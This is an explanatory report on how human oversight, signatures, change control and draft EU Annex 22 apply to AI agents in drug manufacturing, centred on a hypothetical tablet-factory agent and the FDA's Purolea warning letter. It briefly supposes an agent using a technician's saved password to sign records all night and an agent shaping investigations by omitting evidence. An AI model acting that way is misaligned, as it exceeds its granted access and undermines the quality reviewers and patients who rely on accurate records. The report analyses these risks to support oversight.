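# AI agents in validated environments: how human oversight, security review and change control apply to autonomous actions

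## What is a validated environment, and what changes when software acts on its own?

A validated environment is a workplace, such as a drug factory or a clinical trial office, where the company must keep documented evidence that its equipment, procedures and software work as intended, and where nobody may change them without approval. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts impose these rules because patients cannot tell for themselves whether a medicine is sound. They wrote the rules for machines that repeat fixed steps and for people who sign their work. AI agents, which plan their own steps and carry them out in other computer systems, fit neither description. Suppliers are already selling these agents to drug makers, as Drapeau reported in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026).

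### Why testing the tablets is not enough

Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a few. In its *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, the FDA gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. A sample that small can easily miss a large number of bad tablets. If one tablet in a hundred is bad, or 20,000 in all, a random sample of 100 will contain no bad tablets about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If one in a thousand is bad, the sample will miss all 2,000 bad tablets about 90% of the time.

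*Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (GaBI Online, 2012) reports that regulators and manufacturers began to look beyond the finished product in the 1970s, after a series of contamination problems in large bottles of injectable fluid. The FDA wrote in its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product", so the maker has to design it in and control every step. Makers still test finished products, but as a check on a process they already have reason to trust. US law likewise treats a drug made outside the manufacturing rules as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

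In 1987 the FDA defined *validation* as documented evidence giving a high degree of assurance that a process will consistently yield a product that meets its specifications. The agency's current guidance, *Process Validation* (2011), extends this to the whole life of the process. The maker designs the process, shows that it can run reproducibly at commercial scale, and then keeps collecting data to confirm that it stays under control as materials, equipment and staff change. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) treats three consecutive batches made under routine conditions as a generally acceptable minimum for the initial test. The Commission no longer accepts retrospective validation, in which a company relies on past production instead of a planned study.

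The same requirements apply to software. In its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) expects a company to validate a computer system for its intended purpose within a particular process. The supplier's test results are not enough, because the supplier has not tested the system with the company's configuration and for the company's intended use.

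### The working vocabulary

*GxP* refers to the "good practice" rules. The x stands for the activity, which can be manufacturing (GMP), clinical trials (GCP), laboratory work, distribution, or pharmacovigilance (monitoring medicines for side effects). The US version of GMP is called current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP. Its main rules for finished drugs are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

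A tablet factory has to blend the active ingredient evenly through a powder before pressing it. Suppose its engineers blend three full-size batches for 15 minutes each, sample the powder from several places, and find the ingredient evenly spread every time. Their report is the validation of the blending step. The step is in a *validated state* for as long as the report still describes the blender, speed, timing and control software in use. Drapeau calls the validated state a claim about continuity between the tested system and the one now running.

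A production manager now wants to save time by blending faster for ten minutes. The manager must go through *change control*, a procedure that involves describing the change, assessing what it might affect, getting approval, testing it and recording the result. The European Commission defines the purpose of change control as keeping the system in a validated state. The approvers must include the *quality unit*, the people in a drug company with legal authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. The quality unit must also review the production records before any batch leaves, under the eCFR's *Production record review*.

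One night an operator stops the blender after 12 minutes. This is a *deviation*, which Mead's *Deviations Corrective Actions* describes as a failure to meet a specification or follow a procedure properly. The factory must record and justify it, and investigate any unexplained discrepancy. The investigators find that a power dip had reset the blender's timer, and they open a *CAPA*, a corrective and preventive action. Replacing that timer is corrective because it stops the fault from recurring, while replacing the same model on two other blenders is preventive because nothing has gone wrong with them yet. EUPATI's *Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)* takes this distinction from an international quality standard.

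Later somebody changes the time in the electronic batch record from 12 minutes to 15. The *audit trail*, a secure, time-stamped log of who or what created, altered or deleted a record, should still show the old and new values, the name of the person who made the change, the time and the reason. MHRA wants the trail to show "who, what, when and why", and does not want users to be able to switch it off.

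### Human oversight, security review and controlled change

Three duties run through all of this, and they are the ones that agents put under most pressure.

Human oversight means that qualified people check the work and answer for it. US rules already let a machine replace one of the two people required for some tasks. When a worker adds an ingredient to a batch or calculates the yield, a second person must verify it. If automated equipment does the task, one person must still verify the result.

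A documented security review is a written assessment of who and what can reach a regulated record, what they could do to it, and which controls would prevent it. US manufacturers must ensure that only authorised personnel change master production records, and MHRA suggests a risk assessment that maps every process that produces data and its weak points. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a manufacturer that the FDA cited for failing to control who could change its master records. A microbiologist there had also documented samples that nobody took. The FDA put all drugs from the site on an import alert in April 2026.

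Controlled change applies the blender procedure to software too. ECA Academy's *Change Control for Computerised Systems* quotes the EU rules, which allow changes to a computerised system or its configuration only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure.

Similar duties exist outside medicine. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act subjects companies' financial reporting to internal controls. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that its method for validating agents in drug development could also apply to financial reporting, though users would have to redefine what counts as harm and recalibrate the thresholds.

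### What an agent is

Burugupalli and colleagues at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the research contractor IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine define an agentic system as AI software that works towards objectives set by humans by planning, looking up information, using tools, coordinating tasks, and interacting with people and other software. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one.

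*AI in GMP*, by the consultancy EY, points out that drug manufacturers have relied on advanced process control systems for years. These systems read sensors, calculate a response and adjust the equipment without a human, within validated limits. Engineers fix the calculation and its limits in advance, and the systems are deterministic, meaning that identical input always gives identical output. An AI agent, by contrast, may choose a different route to the same goal from one day to the next.

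A chatbot that only drafts text has that same variability, but its output stays on the screen until a person uses it. The same language model can power a chatbot or an agent. It becomes part of an agent when someone gives it tools and the credentials to use them.

People use the word "agent" loosely, though. In its *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) warning letter, the FDA wrote that a firm had used "AI agents" to produce specifications and procedures, but these sound more like a drafting chatbot. Draft Annex 22, the proposed European rules for AI in drug manufacture, does not contain the word, Drapeau notes.

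### Where the old assumptions give way

Conventional software validation assumes that software follows a fixed path. A tester writes a script, enters a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Burugupalli and colleagues argue that this cannot cover an agent, which needs testing over many plausible trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one task.

Software with variable output can have a place in GxP work. Drug makers already validate biological tests whose results naturally vary, and they employ people, whose work varies more. Drapeau and EY both conclude that the rules do not require identical results every time, and they seem right. But a laboratory test varies mostly in the number it returns, and repeated measurement can put bounds on the spread. An agent can also vary in which records it opens and which actions it takes, which is much harder to bound.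 Drapeau attributes the difficulty to a combination of variable output, training data that nobody outside the supplier can inspect, unreliable signals of confidence, and changes that someone else controls.

A known operator is an equally basic assumption. MHRA expects every action to be traceable to a specific individual and rules out shared logins for systems that hold GxP data. If an agent works under an employee's login, the audit trail will name the employee as the author of entries the employee never saw. Giving the agent its own account avoids this, and MHRA allows a company to attribute automatically generated data to the source that produced it. That provision suits a weight reported by a balance, but when an entry reflects a judgement, such as how serious a fault is, it leaves open which person is responsible for the entry.

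Validation also assumes that the software version stays the same. Many companies use a language model over the internet, running on the supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule, and Drapeau stresses that the customer may have no way to notice. In that case nobody at the factory opens a change request, and the validation report no longer describes the software in use. Even a frozen model may behave differently over time if new cases are added every week to the database it searches.

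Finally, GxP work assumes that a reviewer can see what happened at each step. In a paper batch record, staff record each operation as it takes place, but an agent may present only its conclusion. Burugupalli and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past recruitment figures, but the hand-off between them leaves out the hospitals' current capacity. The resulting ranking looks sensible but is misleading. The example fits what the team heard in interviews with 18 specialists, that checking outputs in isolation is not enough.

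### A running example: the tablet-factory agent

In a hypothetical case, the tablet factory installs an agent to help with deviations. The agent reads a new report that a tablet press made tablets above the upper weight limit for eleven minutes. It searches the closed cases and retrieves six that look similar. It then proposes the risk class "minor", opens a CAPA task for a technician to inspect the powder feeder, and drafts an edit to the operating procedure that would have operators check the feeder every 30 minutes instead of every hour.

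Some of these steps only give advice, while others change a regulated record. Burugupalli and colleagues define ten levels of agent autonomy that help to sort them, from plain retrieval (level 1) to software that updates its own decision logic (level 10). They did not score this example, so the placements below are this report's application of their definitions.

| Step | Advises or alters? | Approximate level |
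|---|---|---|
| Reads the deviation report | Neither; it only reads | 1, retrieve |
| Retrieves past cases | Advises | 1 for a plain search, higher once the agent judges relevance |
| Proposes a risk class | Advises, if a person enters the class in the record; alters, if the agent fills in the field | 5, recommend; 7 if it fills in the field |
| Opens a CAPA task | Alters a regulated record | 7, execute bounded actions |
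| Drafts an edit to a procedure | Advises, while the draft stays separate from the approved text | 5, recommend |

The full sequence is riskier than most of its individual steps. Level 8 on the ladder covers agents that plan and carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal. Burugupalli and colleagues give an example close to this one, in which an agent retrieves open findings, drafts responses, routes them for review and tracks them to closure.

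The steps where the agent only advises also deserve suspicion. EY observes that an agent that decides which past deviations are relevant is shaping the evidence for the investigation. If the search missed two earlier weight faults on the same press, the quality reviewer would see only the six cases on the screen. "Minor" would look like a fair rating, and the reviewer would have little reason to object.

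## Who answers for an agent's actions, and can an agent approve or sign?

If the "minor" rating turns out to be wrong, the company and the people who approved the rating are responsible. Under US rules, an agent cannot sign a record, but it can prepare nearly everything that a person signs. The FDA first applied its manufacturing rules in any detail to AI-written documents in an April 2026 warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs.

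### The Purolea warning letter

FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia from 28 to 30 October 2025. The owner told them she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced the firm's drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the approved instructions for making each batch of a product.

The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation. When they told the owner that the law required validation, she replied that she had not known because the AI agent had never told her.

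A firm that uses AI to help write documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. In its letter of 2 April 2026 (number 320-26-58), the FDA cited Purolea for failing to do this under 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. It separately cited Purolea for selling drugs without process validation under 21 CFR 211.100, the rule on production procedures.

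The agency did not object to drafting with AI as such. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, read the letter the same way in an interview for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). Richardson thought the problem was that nobody reviewed the documents and nobody at the firm knew enough to see what was wrong with them.

The most important passage for other companies covers what Purolea, which had stopped making drugs, must do if it starts again. If it then uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, the FDA wrote, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

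This case is a limited guide to others. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It also sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. A commentary in Quality Digest treats all the AI issues in the letter as results of these problems, which seems right. The FDA did not give the firm's size, but it was probably very small, since the owner was producing the specifications herself.

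Purolea also used its agents only to write documents. The FDA did not report that any of them opened a record, changed a setting or released a batch. The letter is therefore indirect evidence of how the agency would treat an agent like the tablet factory's, which can open tasks and fill in fields.

### Why the duty stays with people

The US manufacturing rules in the eCFR date from 1978. Under section 211.22, the quality unit approves or rejects ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, as well as any procedure or specification that could affect the drug's quality. Section 211.100 requires both the departments concerned and the quality unit to approve a production procedure. An agent can help draft the procedure, but it cannot give either approval.

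Neither section uses the word "human," but section 211.25 makes it hard to argue that software can form part of a company's quality unit. It requires each person who makes a drug, or supervises its making, to have suitable education, training and experience. The training must cover the employee's particular operations, and qualified individuals must keep teaching the manufacturing rules often enough that employees stay familiar with them. This is very different from training a language model. The company must also have enough qualified people to do the work and supervise it.

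A company may take outside advice, but section 211.34 requires consultants to be qualified in the subject they advise on, and the company must record their names, addresses and qualifications. Purolea's owner had in effect used an agent as her consultant. The FDA recommended that she hire a consultant qualified under section 211.34 to audit the entire operation.

Section 211.68 lets automated equipment replace one of two people only for weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yields, logging the cleaning of equipment, and carrying out production steps that a person then checks. It does not cover master production records, which one person must prepare and sign and a second must independently check and sign. A company would still need two people for each master record even if its agent drafted the record without errors.

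### Old law or a new expectation?

Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), by a quality lead at the drug maker Takeda and the head of GxPilot, argues that nothing in the law has changed. The FDA needed no special rule for AI because section 211.22(c) already covered documents that nobody had properly reviewed. The FDA could have cited the same two sections if the owner had instead bought template procedures online and adopted them unread, and the templates had left out process validation.

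Others see a new expectation. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* that earlier warning letters about AI concerned whether a product was itself a medical device, whereas this one concerned a company's use of AI to comply with the rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that it is believed to be the first to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. In *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, a post on the blog of the engineering society ISPE, Hubmayr says both that the FDA is applying its existing standard and that it has moved from guidance to enforcement.

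Being first is better evidence of what inspectors now look for than of what the law requires. The FDA's demand that a person clear "any output" is a better argument for novelty. Section 211.22(c) covers only procedures and specifications that affect the drug, and section 211.68 lets a company decide how often to check a computer's inputs and outputs, depending on how complex and reliable the system is. The FDA's sentence to Purolea contains neither limit.

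DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) interprets the sentence broadly, concluding that people must review and approve all AI-generated outputs and that failing to do so is a violation. Under that reading, someone from the tablet factory's quality unit would have to clear the six retrieved cases before anyone relied on them, and the agent could not open a CAPA task on its own. The Pharmaceutical Technology article takes a narrower view: a company need not treat every prompt as a regulated event and can review a draft training outline more lightly than a master production record.

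The narrower reading seems right to the extent that the FDA was writing to one firm with a failing quality unit, gave procedures and specifications as its examples, and cited only existing law. But the agency wrote "any", and an inspector may take that literally. A company that lets an agent act without clearance should at least have its reasons in writing.

### What counts as a signature

Clearance must be documented, and in a drug company that often means a signature. The FDA's Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), defines an electronic signature as a set of computer symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" as the legally binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature.

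The FDA's first draft used the word "person", which in US drug law includes companies. The agency explained in the Federal Register (1997) that it changed the word to "individual" to make clear that these are the signatures of "individual human beings". One commenter wanted another definition in the rule to mention devices alongside persons, since nonhuman entities communicate too. The agency declined because it was mainly concerned with communication among humans.

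Although the rule uses the word "authorized", other parts of it prevent a quality manager from letting an agent apply the manager's signature to every deviation the agent rates as minor. Each signature must be unique to one individual, the company may not reassign it, and only its genuine owner may use it. According to the Federal Register, a deputy who signs for a manager must use the deputy's own name and note on whose behalf they are signing. An agent cannot act as that deputy because it has no signature of its own.

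A signed record must also show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The FDA rejected the idea of replacing the printed name with a user code.

An agent may still write to a record, since Part 11 does not require a signature every time someone saves data. The audit trail can show who did what without one. For each record, then, the company has to ask whether a regulation or its own procedure calls for a person at that point. For the tablet factory, the US rules give roughly these answers:

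| Record | What the agent may prepare | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a production procedure | The draft and the reasons for it | The departments concerned and the quality unit review and approve it |
| Master production record | The draft | One person signs as preparer; a second checks it independently and signs |
| Deviation investigation | Similar past cases, a timeline, a proposed conclusion | The quality unit makes sure that the investigation is complete |
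| Batch release | The assembled file, with gaps flagged | The quality unit reviews the records and approves or rejects the batch |
| CAPA task | The task itself, entered under the agent's own account | Whatever the company's procedure requires, plus clearance on the broad reading of the Purolea letter |

The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) accepts electronic signatures on a master record, even though section 211.186 specifies handwritten ones. The guidance recommends that companies document how they can identify the specific person who signed.

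Part 11 need not cover every draft an agent produces. According to the Pharmaceutical Technology article, the assessment may focus on the system that holds the final approved procedure, unless the company keeps its review history or approvals in the AI tool and relies on them to defend the record. The article advises companies to settle this in writing before an inspection.

### The European Qualified Person

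Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies before each batch goes on sale that it complies with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. A Qualified Person must have practical experience and a university-level education in a field such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, so software cannot hold the role. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, the EU's rules on computerised systems in drug manufacture, a system used for batch release should allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch and should record who did so.

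A Qualified Person relies on other people to test samples, investigate deviations and sign for their work, rather than personally repeating every check. An agent could assemble the batch file and point out missing entries without changing this arrangement. If the agent also judged the deviations, the Qualified Person would be relying on software for something that a trained colleague used to sign for, and would be just as responsible for the batch.

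### An agent using a person's login

Suppose a technician at the tablet factory logs in, starts the agent and goes home. Every entry the agent makes overnight carries the technician's name. Neither the FDA nor MHRA accepts shared logins for work that changes records, and an agent using a person's login raises the same problem, because the records don't show which of them made each change.

The technician could also be blamed if something goes wrong, because Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions initiated under their electronic signatures. Several commenters on the proposed rule asked for exceptions for compromised signatures. The FDA refused to add any, partly to deter people from fabricating "mistakes", but accepted that discipline should have reasonable limits when an employee neither knew nor was at fault. A technician who deliberately left the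 agent logged in would have difficulty claiming not to have known.

The risk is greater if the same password is used to log in and to sign. For signatures that do not use biometrics, Part 11 requires at least two components, such as a user code and a password, for the first signature in a continuous session, but only one for later signatures in that session. If the technician signed something before leaving and the password is saved where the agent can use it, the agent could go on signing as the technician all night. A saved password also defeats Part 11's requirement that companies set up signatures so that misusing one would take at least two people working together.

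The agent should therefore have its own account, with no power to sign. The company also needs to name a person who answers for what the account does.

### One signature for hundreds of actions

Suppose an agent sorts 300 old maintenance notices overnight and closes those it considers resolved. In the morning, a supervisor looks through the list and signs once. Part 11 does not forbid this, because it does not require a signature for each action.

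A stricter rule applies to production steps. When automated equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked it. The FDA interprets this rule as requiring review of the record, including the audit trail, after each significant step, so a single signature at the end of the shift would come too late. The quality unit must also approve each procedure, and one signature on a sample of procedures could not replace that approval.

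A supervisor who spends half an hour on 300 maintenance notices has six seconds for each. If the record gives the meaning of the signature as "reviewed", that is probably false for most of them. The FDA acknowledged in the Federal Register that displaying a signer's name, the time and the meaning is intended to document individual responsibility, not to protect against inaccurate entries. The supervisor would be responsible for all 300 closures, including any that nobody had read.

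The signature could more honestly record only that the supervisor checked 40 randomly chosen notices and approved the other 260 on that basis. The company would need to explain in advance why a sample is enough for this kind of record, and what happens to the other 260 if the supervisor finds an error. Even then, the signature would not prove that the supervisor could spot the errors.

### An agent inside bought software

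A company may not know that it has an agent. The supplier of its deviation-tracking software might add one in an update to merge reports that appear to describe the same fault. If the agent merges reports of two different faults and nobody investigates the second, the company has failed to investigate a deviation.

The FDA reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its drugs whatever its agreements say. The agency was referring to outside factories, laboratories, packagers and labellers, and did not mention software suppliers. The Pharmaceutical Technology article applies the same principle to software suppliers, and the FDA's earlier response to a comment on the proposed Part 11 supports this. The commenter argued that companies need not validate commercial software because it had already been thoroughly validated. The agency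 replied in the Federal Register that such software generally comes with disclaimers about its fitness for use, and that companies have no less need to validate software because someone else wrote it.

A contract cannot move this duty to the supplier, but it can give the company information and some control. DLA Piper suggests that contracts with AI suppliers may need to cover data integrity, validation, change management and compliance with the manufacturing rules. Hubmayr, writing about contract manufacturers and laboratories, considers a quality agreement incomplete if it leaves out AI. He recommends that drug companies ask these partners where they use AI, which sources it draws on, how they record human review, and what triggers revalidation when the model or its prompts change. The factory should ask a software supplier the same questions, and also whether it can switch the agent off.

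## May agents be used in critical manufacturing tasks?

Europe may bar agents that run on large language models from critical manufacturing tasks, even if a qualified person checks everything they produce. In July 2025 the European Commission published draft rules that would exclude these models from manufacturing uses that directly affect patients, products or data. The rules are not in force, and the regulators who wrote them are considering whether to relax them. The United States has no equivalent exclusion.

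### What draft Annex 22 covers

In 2025, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to give AI its own annex in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). They made the decision while revising Annex 11, on computerised systems, and wrote the new annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates in Europe and elsewhere align their standards. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that two FDA employees serve on the drafting group.

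The draft, which also appeared as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine-learning models in *critical applications*, meaning uses with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows a model in these uses only if the model is deterministic (identical input gives identical output) and static (it stops learning before it is put into use). A camera system trained on photographs to reject chipped tablets, and not trained further once in use, could qualify if it also passed the tests the draft requires and stayed under change control.

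The annex excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and adds that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". Without that addition, companies could have tried to justify using language models under Annex 11 and the general rules.

Companies could still use language models for non-critical work. Qualified and trained staff would always be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their intended use. The draft calls this having a human in the loop.

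### Sorting the tablet-factory agent

The draft does not mention agents, but Drapeau points out that its definitions still apply to them. An agent that runs on a large language model is generative. If it learns during use, it is also dynamic, and if it can take different steps when it repeats a task, it is probabilistic. Any one of these properties is enough to exclude it from critical tasks.

The tablet-factory agent is generative and probabilistic, so where it may be used depends on which of its steps are critical. The draft has no similar example, and the answers below are one reading of the definitions.

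| Step | Is it critical? | What the draft would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the deviation report | No, taken alone | The agent may do it |
| Retrieves past cases | Arguable, since a missed case can change the outcome of an investigation | An ordinary keyword search is not machine learning, so the annex does not apply; a language model that judges relevance may be excluded |
| Proposes the risk class "minor" | Probably, since the class affects how thoroughly anyone investigates | A language model should not do it; a frozen, deterministic classifier could |
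| Opens a CAPA task | Arguable; inspecting a feeder does little harm, but the agent is writing to a regulated record | Safest if a person opens the task |
| Drafts an edit to a procedure | No, while the draft stays separate from the approved text | The agent may do it, and a qualified person answers for the result |

Much depends on the word "direct", which the draft does not define. The draft gives the factory little support for arguing that the agent's rating affects the product only indirectly because a quality reviewer makes the final decision. Its rules for models that feed into a human's decision are part of an annex about critical applications, so a use can evidently be critical even when a person makes the final decision.

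The meaning of "static" is also unclear. The glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed, but the scope section describes it as one that does not adapt its performance during use "by incorporating new data". An agent with frozen parameters that searches a growing database of closed deviations meets the glossary's definition but may not meet the scope section's description.

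The factory could have a frozen classifier rate the deviation while the language model gathers the documents and writes the text. The draft allows for models made up of several smaller ones. But if the classifier rated a summary written by the language model, a missing detail could still push the rating towards "minor". The factory would do better to give the classifier the technician's original report.

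### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is why, as Drapeau explains, the same question can get two different answers.

A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

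*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Suppose the agent is about to write the risk class and only two tokens are possible: "minor", with a score of 2, and "major", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent writes "minor" about 73% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 88% of the time. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score.

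Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but outputs can still differ. Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In a common number format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 in one order and 0.6000000000000001 in another. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that choice. In an agent, one changed word in a search query can bring back different documents and lead to different actions.

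Engineers can remove this variation too, by running a fixed copy of the model on fixed hardware and software, with calculations that add numbers in the same order however busy the system is. The model runs somewhat more slowly this way, and a company renting a model over the internet rarely has the control this requires.

If the factory did all this, its language model would meet the draft's definition of a deterministic model, but the draft would still exclude language models by name. The exclusion begins "Following the above", and the passages above it concern static and deterministic models, so the factory could argue that the reason for the exclusion no longer applied. An inspector could reply that the text excludes language models without exception.

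Producing identical output from identical input would also be less useful in an agent than in a tablet camera, because the agent's input includes its search results, which change as the database grows.

### Does good manufacturing practice require identical output?

Acharya, in *Autonomy Without Architecture*, an opinion piece on ISPE's blog, writes that AI systems are probabilistic and "regulated environments require determinism". Determinism is useful because a tester who has seen a system answer a question correctly once can expect the same answer again. An investigator can also rerun a decision months later and get the same result. If the answer to an old question changes, that shows somebody has altered the system.

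But Acharya does not require the agent itself to be deterministic, and instead proposes surrounding it with fixed controls: automatic checks of its terms against approved medical dictionaries, limited permission to write to records, and points where a qualified person must approve the next step. This is a much weaker requirement than the draft's. Acharya also argues that under Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, probabilistic reasoning cannot excuse a data failure. That may be true, but Part 11 requires companies to validate their systems for "consistent intended performance", and a system can perform consistently without producing the same wording every time.

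Drapeau and EY take the opposite view. Drapeau points out that companies already manage variability in tests with acceptance limits and regular monitoring, and variability in people with training, procedures and assigned responsibilities.

Drapeau's best example is a media fill, in which the operators of a sterile production line do their normal work with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, to see whether anything grows in it. The test covers the room, the equipment and the people together, and one operator's technique can make it fail. Drapeau would likewise test one version of an AI system together with the person who uses it, for one defined task.

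The draft itself provides another argument for this side. It tells companies to judge a model by measures such as sensitivity, the share of real defects that the model catches, which make sense only if the model sometimes makes mistakes. The draft therefore already accepts a deterministic model with a known error rate, and a company could in principle measure a language model's error rate too, by running each test case many times.

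Reproducible output can also be reproducibly wrong. Take the agent that gives "minor" a probability of 73%, and suppose the right answer is "major". At a temperature of zero it will be wrong every time, and nobody who reruns it will notice anything odd. At a temperature of 1, five runs will produce at least one "major" about 79% of the time, which would tell the reviewer that the case was not clear-cut. (This would not work with a model that was wrong and nearly certain.)

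In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a real case of consistent error. A European drug company had built an AI tool to classify deviations, and its quality team approved each classification. When the team compared several months of results by site, they found the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low. Its training data came from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it gave a low score. Some of the deviations should have been rated high risk. Bhandari does not report whether the tool was deterministic, but making it deterministic would not have prevented the errors.

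The same case shows a weakness in comparing agents with people. A technician with a bad habit affects only the deviations they handle, while a flawed model can make the same mistake at every site that uses it, and each result may look reasonable to the person approving it. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, which gives colleagues a chance to catch them.

EY would require agents to be traceable rather than deterministic. If an agent selects the evidence for an investigation, the company using it must be able to trace why it chose some data and left out the rest. EY thinks that a defined set of sources, full logs and version control make this possible. These controls would show which records the agent opened, but not necessarily why. A company could ask the agent for its reasons, but Drapeau warns that the reply is just more model output and may not describe how the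 model reached its answer.

On determinism, Drapeau and EY have the better case. Determinism is useful for testing and investigation, but it is a poor way to decide which systems are safe enough for critical work. The exclusion of language models could still be right for other reasons, such as hidden training data and unannounced changes by the supplier, which would remain problems even if a model always gave the same output for the same input.

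### From an exclusion to guardrails

The Commission opened its consultation on 7 July 2025, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported, and closed it three months later. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* asked the drafters to make clear that quality risk management applies to AI. Under this existing practice, controls are stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

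At the February meeting, trade associations asked to be allowed to use language models even in critical applications, under a robust, risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were in "listening mode" and had no position yet. They also warned the associations not to expect very detailed rules, because much depends on context.

By May the drafting group was considering whether the text could focus on how a model affects the product and the patient, and how a company can reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of inspectors, described this change to O'Connell in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). Under this approach, the main issue for the tablet-factory agent would be how much harm a wrong "minor" could do and how likely someone would be to catch it.

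EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it privately on the second. The main topic was guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag unacceptable inputs, outputs or actions. In the tablet factory, a simple guardrail could stop the agent from proposing "minor" whenever a tablet's weight is outside the approved limits.

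The questions that EMA sent to the experts, in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, show what still worried the regulators:

- How reliably can guardrails prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when they fail?
- How much human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and is it enough?
- How can guardrails keep working when the model underneath them changes, or when an outside company runs them?
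- What evidence would a company need to show that its guardrails work?
- How should a company manage uses in which faults are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough?

EMA also asked whether the effort might sometimes be so disproportionate that companies should not use generative AI for the task at all. EU law already requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch, so software may not make that decision. A short list of other decisions that software may not make would be easier to defend than the present exclusion, because the drafters could give a reason for each one.

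Rating deviations is a hard case for such a list. The guardrail on tablet weight is easy to build because the limit is a number, but no comparable rule can check whether the agent has overlooked a relevant past case, and the reviewer may be unable to tell either. EMA asked about this kind of fault, which is hard to detect and may matter a great deal.

The open session probably leaned towards the industry's view, because the leaders of all six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) came from the drug makers' federation EFPIA, the Parenteral Drug Association or ISPE. However, EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and it asked the topic leaders to present points on which the experts disagreed. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

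### Where the draft stood in December 2026

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. The inspectors could meet the first target and still leave the Commission time to publish by the second date. However, the expected publication date has slipped since February, when EMA expected publication by the end of 2026.

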